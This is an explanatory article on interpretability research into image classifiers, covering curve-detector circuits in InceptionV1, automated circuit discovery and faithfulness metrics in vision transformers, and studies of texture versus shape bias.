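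Feature visualization produced curves every time, even with a diversity term. But such pictures show little about weaker activations, so the team also sampled photographs from the whole activation range of unit 379. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations, and his labels matched them well. The strongest activations came from curves at the right orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Before ReLU, values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away.

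Unit 379 is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata saw no curve in many of the weakly activating images. These images matter less when measured by their share of the total activation than by their number. If a unit has an activation of 10 for 90 images and 200 for another ten, the strong responses are only 10% of the cases but 2,000/2,900, or 69%, of the total activation that later layers receive. Measured by share of total activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's activity.

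The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Many of the images without a curve label turned out to contain faint curves. Cammarata had found these hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. Still, 45% is a large remainder, and the people who checked it expected to find curves.

Many of the photographs that activated unit 379 most were of clocks, so it might have been detecting clocks rather than curves. One way to test this is to calculate how much each unit in module 3a contributed:

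activation before ReLU = bias + Σ (weight × activation in module 3a)

Suppose a unit responds to a photograph of a clock, and each unit in an earlier layer contributes its connection weight times its activation. A curve detector contributes 3 × 5 = 15, a line detector 2 × 2 = 4, and a texture detector −1 × 3 = −3. Most of the response then comes from the curve detector. If the unit detected clocks, units that respond to the hands or numerals should also contribute a lot. Cammarata and colleagues made pictures of the actual products, and the pictures showed the curves in the photographs.

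Drawings provided a cleaner test because they contain no objects. Simple drawn curves activated the units by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image in the dataset. The team also drew angles to find out whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the units. An angle activated a unit when one of its arms lay along the tangent of the unit's preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. Rounding off the corner raised the activation further, so the units respond to curvature as well as orientation.

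The claim about orientation holds less well. When the team rotated a photograph of a curve, one unit's activation faded as the next unit's rose, but the ten units leave two large gaps in the orientations they cover. Units that respond to two orientations help fill these gaps, as do some of the dictionary entries Gorton later found.

### From edges to curves

*Curve Circuits* follows the connections of these units back through five layers to the pixels:

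| Stage | Units that lead to the curve detectors |
|---|---|
| First convolution | Gabor filters, which detect an edge or stripe at one angle |
| Second convolution | Rough line detectors |
| Third convolution | Lines, and small or rough curves |
| Module 3a | Early curve detectors, which also respond weakly to the opposite curve |
| Module 3b | Curve detectors without this second response |

*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes how pairs of Gabor filters combine in the second convolution. The two-weight edge filter from earlier shows why this is useful. For neighbouring pixels a and b, the filter and its reverse give

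ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = |a − b|

One filter detects edges that go from white to black, and another detects edges that go from black to white. The sum of their outputs is 1 for either kind of edge, so it detects an edge whichever side is dark.

In the third convolution, some units respond to several nested curves with the same orientation. Cammarata and colleagues believe these units help later curve detectors respond to a wide range of radii.

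The weights between modules 3a and 3b are the easiest to read. The connection between one early curve detector and one later one is a grid of 5 by 5 weights, one for each relative position. *Zoom In* shows that if both units prefer the same orientation, the grid has a band of strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The following grid is an invented example for two units that detect arches:

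```
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   2   3   2   0
 2   0  -1   0   2
 0  -1  -1  -1   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

Suppose the early detector has an activation of 1 at each of the five positions with positive weights. The sum is 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11. If the five activations instead lie in a straight row across the middle, the sum is 2 + 0 − 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. With a bias of −5, the later detector outputs 6 for the arch and 0 for the row. It therefore responds to short arches only if they lie along a longer arch.

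At each point, the early detector has to match the curve's direction there (its tangent). An arch slopes upwards on its left side and downwards on its right, so an early detector with a slightly different orientation often has larger weights on the side of the curve that it matches better.

Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve. This could explain why the weak response to opposite curves disappears in module 3b. Suppose an early arch detector gives 1 for an arch and 0.3 for an upside-down arch, and its opposite gives 0.3 and 1. If the later unit adds the first and subtracts the second, the results are:

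| Curve | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Upside-down arch | 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 | 0 |

The ten units have approximately the same weights, but rotated. To turn the arch detector into a detector for curves that open to the right or left, one rotates the grid by 90 degrees and replaces each early detector with the one that prefers the rotated curve. Olah's group calls this equivariance, and it allows one description to cover the whole family.

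The grids simplify the network slightly. InceptionV1 first compresses the channels of module 3a into a smaller number, applies ReLU, and then applies the 5-by-5 filters. *Zoom In* multiplies the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between them.

Some properties of the curve detectors also remain unexplained. For example, they respond more strongly when short lines cross the edge of the curve at right angles, like the spokes of a wheel. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that this might help the network detect wheels or fur, or might be a side effect of how the circuit detects lines, but they do not favour any of these explanations.

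### Other patterns built in the same way

The curve detectors feed units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes in module 4a. One unit there looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds confusingly at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues say it is a judgment call whether such a unit detects a shape or an object.

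*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) provides independent evidence that circle detectors combine curves. It examines a unit in AlexNet's fourth layer that responds to concentric circles. Its pruning method removes weights while trying to preserve a unit's response to chosen images. The weights needed for arcs at different rotations overlapped by less than 10% in every layer, whereas arcs with the same rotation but different sizes used the same weights. The unit therefore seems to combine separate detectors for different parts of the circle.

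The approach also works for patterns that nobody expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in module 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. They seem to help find the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background. According to Olah's talk, these detectors combine fine-detail and smooth-area units from the previous layer, and their weights also rotate with the preferred orientation.

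### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

To test this account, the group rebuilt the curve detectors without training. Olah (2020) says in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the team wrote a small Python program to fill in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, working from their understanding of the algorithm rather than copying the original weights. The circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters, but the task is manageable because a program can generate a whole family of units by rotating one design.

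The team then gave both networks the same drawn curves. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial units approximate the natural ones well, but not exactly, across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial units were also less robust to changes in colour and texture. Because the comparison used drawings, it doesn't show how closely the two sets of units would agree on photographs.

The reconstruction proves that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses only this algorithm, since networks with different weights can respond similarly to the same drawings. *Zoom In* reports no sign of a second cause of activation in the original weights, but says there are many smaller weights whose role nobody understands. Small weights can matter in large numbers, since a thousand contributions of 0.01 add up to 10, almost as much as the 11 from the five strong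 weights in the arch example.

### A car detector and what follows it

A unit in module 4c detects cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies from the previous layer. Its weights also specify an arrangement, with windows at the top of the filter and wheels at the bottom. A list of the previous layer's patterns would include windows and wheels but not this arrangement, so it would be the same for a network that responded to the parts in any arrangement.

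*Zoom In* found that the network spreads the car feature from module 4c over several units in module 4d that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, instead of building another car detector. Separate descriptions of the two layers would include a car detector in 4c and dog detectors that also respond to cars in 4d. The weights show that these responses to cars come from the car detector in 4c, but without that information they might look like errors.

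*Zoom In* treats this as an example of superposition, which works as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together. But superposition makes the weights leading to the next layer much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A researcher can't tell from the weight alone which of these the network uses. In his talk, Olah says that researchers can't really know what the weights are doing without understanding superposition.

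### How well do people understand these circuits?

The account of the curve detectors predicts responses to new images well, which is the first test of understanding. It predicts which orientations will activate a unit and that angles will activate it less than curves, but it doesn't predict exact activations. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve moved the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the units fragile and found the same problem as early as the second convolution.

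A circuit for dogs' heads is the best example of the second test, predicting the effect of an intervention. *Zoom In* describes two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, which inhibit each other over three layers. Later units combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. If this is correct, removing a detector from the right-facing pathway should mainly affect animals that face right. Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector caused the network to misclassify such animals. The description of the curve circuit supports similar predictions about the circle and spiral detectors that use it, but not about particular class scores.

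The curve circuit passes the third test, which is to rebuild the function, better than any other example in InceptionV1. No comparable reconstruction exists for the car or dog-head circuits, whose inputs are complicated detectors.

These circuits cover a small part of the network. In 2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. He describes understanding what a neuron responds to as only the first step, with understanding the weights as the second. He added that no one understood any non-trivial neural network.

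The work is also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They say that most units don't need such detailed study, since they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. That is reasonable for exploring a network, but a first glance would not have revealed the gaps between orientations or ruled out a clock detector.

Language models might eventually do much of this work. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), researchers asked language models to interpret small image classifiers from their weights. By their own account, the models did not follow the signals all the way from the pixels to the class scores. One traced the evidence for a class through only 7 of the 77 channels in a layer. Another, examining a classifier of satellite images, linked a feature for green to the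 class for trees but called that class "frog".

InceptionV1 also dates from 2014, so the results may not all carry over to newer networks. *Zoom In* reports curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but calls its evidence for such similarities anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identifies features in vision transformers that respond to drawn curves at particular angles. Networks with the same detectors may still build them differently. A transformer's attention blocks recalculate for every image how much information moves between positions, so they lack the fixed grid of weights between positions that can be read in InceptionV1.

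Even a complete account of the curve detectors would leave the class decision unexplained. The circuit ends in module 3b, seven modules before the class scores. It can explain why a unit responds to the curve of a husky's tail, but it can't show whether that response favours "Siberian husky" over "Eskimo dog". *Zoom In* predicts that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a whole network into statements about circuits. The car circuit reaches module 4d, but three modules still separate it from the class scores, and they take input from units that respond to both cars and dogs.

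## Can the connections across all layers be traced automatically?

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, and the curve circuit ends well before the class scores. Automated methods instead start with a behaviour, such as recognising zebras, and use a program to search the network for the connections it depends on.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* applied such a search to one unit in AlexNet's third layer. The unit depends on 12,864 kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another. A circuit with only 13 of them produced activations highly correlated with the unit's original ones and was small enough to draw in a single diagram. However, the circuit explains only this unit and does not explain how the network reaches a class score.

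### Swapping activations between two images

Later blocks in a vision transformer receive the sum of what earlier blocks added to the residual stream, so we can draw the network as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge from node u to node v represents the part of v's input that came from u.

Activation patching tests an edge by replacing what it carries. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, introduced Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), which does this for image classifiers. It works as follows:

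1. Run a photograph of a zebra through the network and record every node's output.
2. Mark the zebra's outline, let an inpainting model fill it with plausible background, and record the outputs for this picture too.
3. Run the zebra photograph again, but on chosen edges use the values recorded for the painted-out picture.

The input to node v is then

Σ [ i · rᵤ(x) + (1 − i) · rᵤ(x̃) ]

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes u, rᵤ(x) is u's contribution for the original photograph, and rᵤ(x̃) is its contribution for the painted-out one. The number i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the proposed circuit and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with three senders and one number each:

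| Sender | Zebra photograph | Zebra painted out |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 0.5 |
| Head B | 1 | 1 |
| MLP block C | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total input to v | 6 | 3 |

If only the edge from head A is in the circuit, v receives 3 + 1 + 1.5 = 5.5, close to the original 6. Dropping the edge from head B changes nothing, because head B sends the same value for both pictures. It may be sending information about the grass.

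Żukowska and colleagues chose this design so that circuits would reflect the object and not its background. However, the edges outside the circuit still carry information about the background, which can help the network classify the image correctly. Ghiasi and colleagues found that a vision transformer could often recognise the class from the background alone. A zebra circuit may therefore leave out some of the evidence the network uses.

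*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced the search procedure, called ACDC, for language models. The program starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. It removes an edge if the swap changes the result by less than a set threshold, then tests the next edge on the reduced graph. Vi-CD measures the change in the class score, using 128 correctly classified photographs of the class. To save time, it treats the input to all the heads in a layer as one node. For a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, this leaves 2,041 edges to test instead of 11,611.

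### Measuring faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if the network behaves as before when only the circuit is left to do the work. Żukowska and colleagues require

M(all edges) − M(circuit) ≤ ε

where M measures performance and ε is the largest loss they accept. They remove edges according to the class score but measure M as accuracy, so the final test isn't on the same quantity that guided the search.

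*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a version that gives a share:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the result when the researcher ablates every node. If the zebra score is 10 for the full network, 2 with everything ablated and 8.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is (8.4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.8. The same work measures completeness by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest intact. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the score should fall to about 2.

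The result depends heavily on the details of the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that a circuit's score can change with how researchers ablate the rest of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests on language models. One kept only the edges in the circuit, and the other kept every edge leaving any node where a circuit edge began. The second test raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

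### What Vi-CD found

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with two faster methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of a swap. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of the score. This estimate fails where the score has levelled off. In the earlier zebra example, where the score is 5 − ReLU(1 − c), the gradient at c = 2 is 0, so EAP predicts no effect from swapping c = 2 for c = 0, although the score falls by 1. EAP-IG, a refinement, averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. Here the gradient is 0 for half the way and 1 for the other half, so EAP-IG correctly estimates a fall of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

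On a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD's circuits recognised their class with near-perfect accuracy while keeping roughly 200 of the 2,041 edges (fewer than 10%). EAP-IG's circuits needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing edges at random. However, Vi-CD takes a lot of compute because it has to test every edge at least once.

The accuracy figure is a weak test because all the test photographs for a zebra circuit show zebras, so a circuit that answered "zebra" to everything would score 100%. In a further experiment that partly addresses this, Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits for two classes, and the result could tell the classes apart without further training. Circuits that only pushed the answer towards their own class, whatever the picture, could not have done this.

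The team also used Jaccard similarity to measure how much pairs of circuits overlap. This is the same calculation as intersection over union, but it counts edges instead of pixels.

In a version of CLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis shared many more connections with the circuit for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles. The network seems to use many of the same connections for similar classes.

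But when the team repeated the search with different photographs from the same class, the circuits also differed, with a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges with a similarity of 0.6 share 150 of their 250 distinct edges, so up to a quarter of such a circuit can change from one run to the next.

### Redundant network or unreliable method?

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network. In the earlier example of two units that both detect snow, the search can remove either one without any loss, but then has to keep the other. Small differences between photographs may decide which one it removes. The resulting circuit would be faithful but incomplete in both cases.

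Work on language models supports the view that differently wired circuits can do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed even between repeated runs with equally common words. Yet the edges specific to one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the team trained small models to follow two separate rules, the same tests did detect a difference in function. But if the core is enough, many of the edges that vary may be unnecessary for the task rather than alternative ways of doing it.

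There is also evidence that some of the variation comes from the method rather than from redundancy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of patching each edge in a small language model and found that it varied greatly from one input to another. A circuit is therefore an estimate from a sample, and they recommend reporting how much it changes with the sample. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a more principled way of scoring edges gave circuits at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about as faithful.

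Vi-CD's own results support this. The overlap between runs rose steadily as Żukowska and colleagues increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128, so some of the remaining difference is probably sampling error. Most edges from attention heads were unstable, possibly because heads duplicate one another or because they respond to details that differ between photographs.

Redundancy and sampling error probably both contribute. To separate them, one could keep only the edges that appear in nearly every run and measure the accuracy of this core. If it worked as well as the full circuits, the other edges would be unnecessary. If it failed while each full circuit succeeded, the network would probably have real alternative routes. In either case, a single run gives one possible zebra circuit, and a different sample of photographs would give another.

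### Can a circuit be used to change the network's answers?

A stronger test is to use a circuit to change behaviour in a predictable way. Text written on a picture can make CLIP name the written word instead of the object. To find the circuit behind this error, Żukowska and colleagues treated the picture with text as the original and the same picture without text as the corrupted version. For each component in the circuit, they then calculated the average direction in which the text shifted that component's activations.

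Their steering method removes this direction from a component's output h:

h′ = h − α · ReLU(c) · v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

The researcher sets the strength α. For h = (2, 1) and v = (1, 0), c is 2, so steering with α = 1 gives (0, 1). Because of the ReLU, steering changes nothing if the activation points away from v. The table shows averages over 13 words that had misled the model effectively.

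| Text on the picture | Answers matching the text | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The team reported results at the steering strength that cut the attacks' success by 90%, so the size of that drop partly reflects their choice of strength. A more informative result is that steering restored much of the lost accuracy while only slightly reducing performance on ordinary pictures, except with text along the border. Steering the same number of random edges reduced the errors much less. Steering edges from outside the circuit helped little until it badly damaged the model's general performance.

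In another test, CLIP matched harmless pictures to captions with inserted weapon words 11.7% of the time. Steering with a circuit for assault rifles reduced this to 5.2%. Steering with random edges reduced it to 9.1%, so about 40% of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

These results are good causal evidence that the circuits include components that matter for the error. They are weaker evidence about the exact connections between components, because the method changes the outputs of the components where the circuits' edges begin.

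### Guaranteeing a stable circuit

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) deals with unstable circuits by leaving out the parts that vary. Its procedure, which can be added to any discovery method, deletes each photograph from the sample with probability p, runs the method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if the evidence shows that the method would select it in more than a fraction τ of such runs.

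The resulting decisions are guaranteed to stay the same after up to r changes to the original sample, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one photograph:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For images, the team used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed photograph. Raising p to 0.99 extends the guarantee to 59 changed photographs, but the method would then receive an average of half a photograph per run from a sample of 50. The larger guarantee became practical with 1,000 photographs per class.

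The image circuits in this study are sets of channels, not edges. The table gives the best accuracy for ResNet-101, a 101-layer residual network, on the photographs used to find the circuits.

| What the researchers kept | Share of channels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 78% |
| Ordinary circuit | 70% | 83% |
| Certified circuit | 34% | 95% |

For a vision transformer, certification improved the best accuracy by no more than about two points.

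A circuit that is more accurate than the whole network doesn't reproduce the network's behaviour. On a collection of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. The circuits even scored 98% on pictures of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where no class name can be correct. This suggests that removing the other channels biases the network towards the circuit's own class.

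A stable circuit can also omit channels that the network uses. For digital watches, certification dropped channels that responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues describe such channels as spurious, but the original network may well use wrists to recognise watches. If two channels both detect snow and each is selected in half the runs, certification excludes both, even though the network needs at least one of them.

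### Replacing the MLP blocks with readable parts

Vi-CD treats each MLP block as a single node, so its circuits can't show what happens inside one. According to *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), no automated circuit-discovery method simplified the computation inside these blocks as of early 2025. Transcoders offer a way to do so. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes an MLP block's input and predicts its output from a small number of active features, so it can replace the block.

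A cross-layer transcoder also uses features from earlier layers. Anthropic developed the method for language models, as *CLT-Forge* (2026) recounts, and Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied it to CLIP. They reconstruct the output of the MLP block in layer j as

ŷⱼ = z₁W₁→ⱼ + z₂W₂→ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼ→ⱼ

where zᵢ lists the active features in layer i, and the weights Wᵢ→ⱼ turn those features into a contribution to layer j. Training makes ŷⱼ as close as possible to the block's real output. In the main version, at most 128 features are active at each position in each layer.

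Because the reconstruction is a sum, one can calculate each layer's share of it:

share of layer i = (contribution of layer i · ŷⱼ) / ‖ŷⱼ‖²

Suppose that three layers contribute to an output with two numbers:

| Source | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (1, 2) | 0.44 |
| Layer 2 | (−1, 0) | −0.12 |
| Layer 3 | (3, 2) | 0.68 |
| Sum | (3, 4) | 1.00 |

A negative share means that the layer's contribution partly opposes the total.

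Chatzoudis and colleagues found that at the patch positions, each layer's output depended mostly on features from that same layer. At the class token, the contributions came from many layers, and several early layers contributed at least as much as the last one.

The formula doesn't show how information travels from the patches to the class token, because it works on one position at a time. The early features it finds contributing to the class token are therefore features of the class token itself. Information from the patches can reach the class token only through attention, which the transcoder doesn't model.

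### How good are the replacements?

To test the transcoders, Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced CLIP's MLP blocks with them and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Each transcoder received the output of the previous ones, so errors could build up.

| MLP blocks replaced | Positions | Single-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.65% | 61.65% |
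| Last 5 | All | 61.10% | 62.08% |
| Last 9 | All | 56.16% | 54.84% |
| All 12 | Class token only | 61.40% | 61.74% |
| All 12 | All | 53.89% | 51.12% |

Replacing all the blocks with transcoders at every position lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points. A graph built from these transcoders would therefore describe a noticeably worse classifier than the original.

The almost perfect result for the class token is weaker evidence than it looks. In the vision transformer that Ghiasi and colleagues tested, most of the necessary information could reach the class token in the last layer. If the same is true of CLIP, even poor replacements in the class token's early layers might have little effect on the result. Removing the class token's MLP outputs altogether would be a useful comparison.

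Single-layer transcoders are about as accurate as cross-layer ones, although they attribute everything to the current layer by design. We therefore can't use accuracy to judge which account is closer to how CLIP works. In the original network, earlier layers can affect an MLP block only through its input. A contribution from layer 2 to layer 9 summarises this indirect influence rather than a direct connection between the two MLP blocks.

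Chatzoudis and colleagues also tested the shares by changing the reconstruction of the last layer. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, removing the largest contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four largest had almost no effect, so the shares did identify an important layer. They were less informative on CIFAR-100, where removing the largest contribution lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 59.7% and keeping only the four largest lowered it to 60.0%.

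Attention remains the largest gap in automatic tracing. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for models that process images and text by holding the attention patterns fixed at their values for one input. Such a graph can show what an attention head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the first position. Human experts also have to derive the final circuit from the graph, so the tracing is only partly automatic.

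### What does an edge carry?

An edge in a Vi-CD circuit shows that the class score depends on what one component sends to another, but not what that signal represents. In a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, a component contributes 768 numbers at each of 197 positions, or 151,296 numbers. These could represent stripes, the outline of a leg and much else at once. For this reason, Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of neurons.

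Some methods produce finer graphs. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) starts from neurons that respond unusually strongly to a picture and follows their connections from layer to layer. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used single-layer transcoders to trace how CLIP connects icons with abstract words such as "angry". They gave each feature names based on which labelled items tended to be present when it was active. Features for colours and shapes dominated, but the share of features for objects, text and abstract ideas grew in later layers.

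When Ding and colleagues added strong noise to features that carried half of the measured influence, the probability of the right word fell about sevenfold. Noise in random features had a far smaller effect. To restore the score almost fully, they had to keep 3–4% of the active features outside the circuit as well as the circuit itself. They describe their circuits as approximations and not the only cause of the answer.

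The names can also be misleading. For each icon, the program shows only the names of things that a language model had marked as present. For example, it calls a feature that responds to both red and circles "red" when the icon has no circle. This makes the names fit the icon, but it can hide that a feature responds to several things.

Even an accurate name for every node would not explain why the computation works. The weights in the curve circuit explain why a unit responds more to an arch than to a straight row of short curves, in enough detail for Olah's group to rebuild the detector. A list of 200 edges gives no such explanation of the MLP blocks they connect, which still run in full with about 4.7 million weights each. Someone with the list could predict that cutting certain edges will lower the zebra score, but couldn't use it to write new weights that recognise a zebra.

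## Does a list of detected parts explain how an object is recognised?

Suppose that a classifier's late layers contain units that detect dogs' eyes, ears and noses, all correctly labelled. For one photograph, the eyes add 2 to the dog score, the ears 1 and the nose 1.5. The network calls a picture a dog if the score is above 4. It might simply add these numbers, or it might add them but set the score to 0 unless the eyes are above the nose. Someone then cuts up the photograph and rearranges the pieces so that each part stays intact but the nose is above the eyes.

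| Picture | Eyes | Ears | Nose | Adding rule | Rule that also checks the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact dog | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5, dog | 4.5, dog |
| Scrambled dog | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5, dog | 0, not a dog |

The detectors respond identically to both pictures, so a list of detected parts can't show which rule the network uses. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs can't show this either, because nearly all the dogs in them have their eyes above their noses.

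Even if a complete list includes a unit that computes the arrangement of the parts, the unit's label may not mention the arrangement. Suppose a later unit in one network responds to eyes above a nose, and a later unit in the other responds to eyes and a nose in any position. Photographs of dogs' faces would activate both units strongly, and both would probably get the label "dog's face". To tell them apart, a researcher would need to test them on scrambled pictures or examine their weights. The weights of the car detector in module 4c, for example, show that it responds to windows above wheels.

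### Classifiers that only add

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers that follow the adding rule by design. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which many 3-by-3 filters shrink to single pixels, so that no unit's receptive field is wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network describes each small patch by 2,048 numbers and computes

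class score = average over all patches of (class weights · patch description)

A BagNet can detect an eye within a patch, but it never compares the positions of two patches. Using 33-pixel patches, it included the correct class in its top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Using 17-pixel patches, it did so for 80.5%, matching AlexNet. A classifier can therefore do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of an object's larger parts.

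The design also makes it easy to see which patches determined the answer. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, from fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up. They confuse typewriters with handheld computers because of the keys. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

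To find out whether ordinary networks also add up local evidence, they covered patches of a picture one at a time and then all together. For the two dog rules, the score falls by these amounts:

| Covered part | Adding rule | Rule that also checks the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 2 | 4.5 |
| Nose | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Eyes and nose together | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The separate effects add up to the joint effect under the adding rule, but to 9, twice the joint effect, under the other rule. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16 behaved much like an adding model for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts, so the adding rule describes them less well.

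VGG-16 was also fairly accurate on pictures that a program had turned into textures, which keep local patterns but destroy the overall shape. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find such pictures much harder. The program builds these pictures by matching statistics of hidden activations, which may give a network an advantage over people. The program also doesn't work with residual networks, so this result may not apply to them.

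### Do classifiers prefer texture to shape?

A picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant puts two kinds of evidence in conflict. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 such pictures by style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four networks in the study had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The measure was

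shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Researchers found detectors for curves, wheels and dogs' heads in GoogLeNet. When shown images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the network followed the texture in more than two thirds of the answers that matched either object. Nobody could have predicted this result from a list of those detectors.

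The preference also depends on training. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so local texture no longer indicates the class. Its shape share was 81%. BagNets did badly on this dataset. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of images when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylized ones.

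Later work has cast doubt on the size of the texture preference. The texture in these pictures fills the background, which gives it an advantage. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose proportionally as the background faded from white to the texture. The preference score also ignores answers that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model that names the shape correctly 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one that does so 80% and 20% of the time. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all the classes, the networks named the shape in only 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%.

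Kim and colleagues made separate pictures for shape and texture, using ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. They measured sensitivity to each cue as the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct class in the model's list of answers. If the correct class comes first, second and fourth for three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's total sensitivity, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the older pictures. Because none of the new pictures contain conflicting cues, the new measure shows how well a model can use each cue, but not which it would follow in a conflict.

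### Taking one kind of evidence away

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of evidence at a time instead of setting different kinds in conflict. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, and a smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced texture. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

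| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
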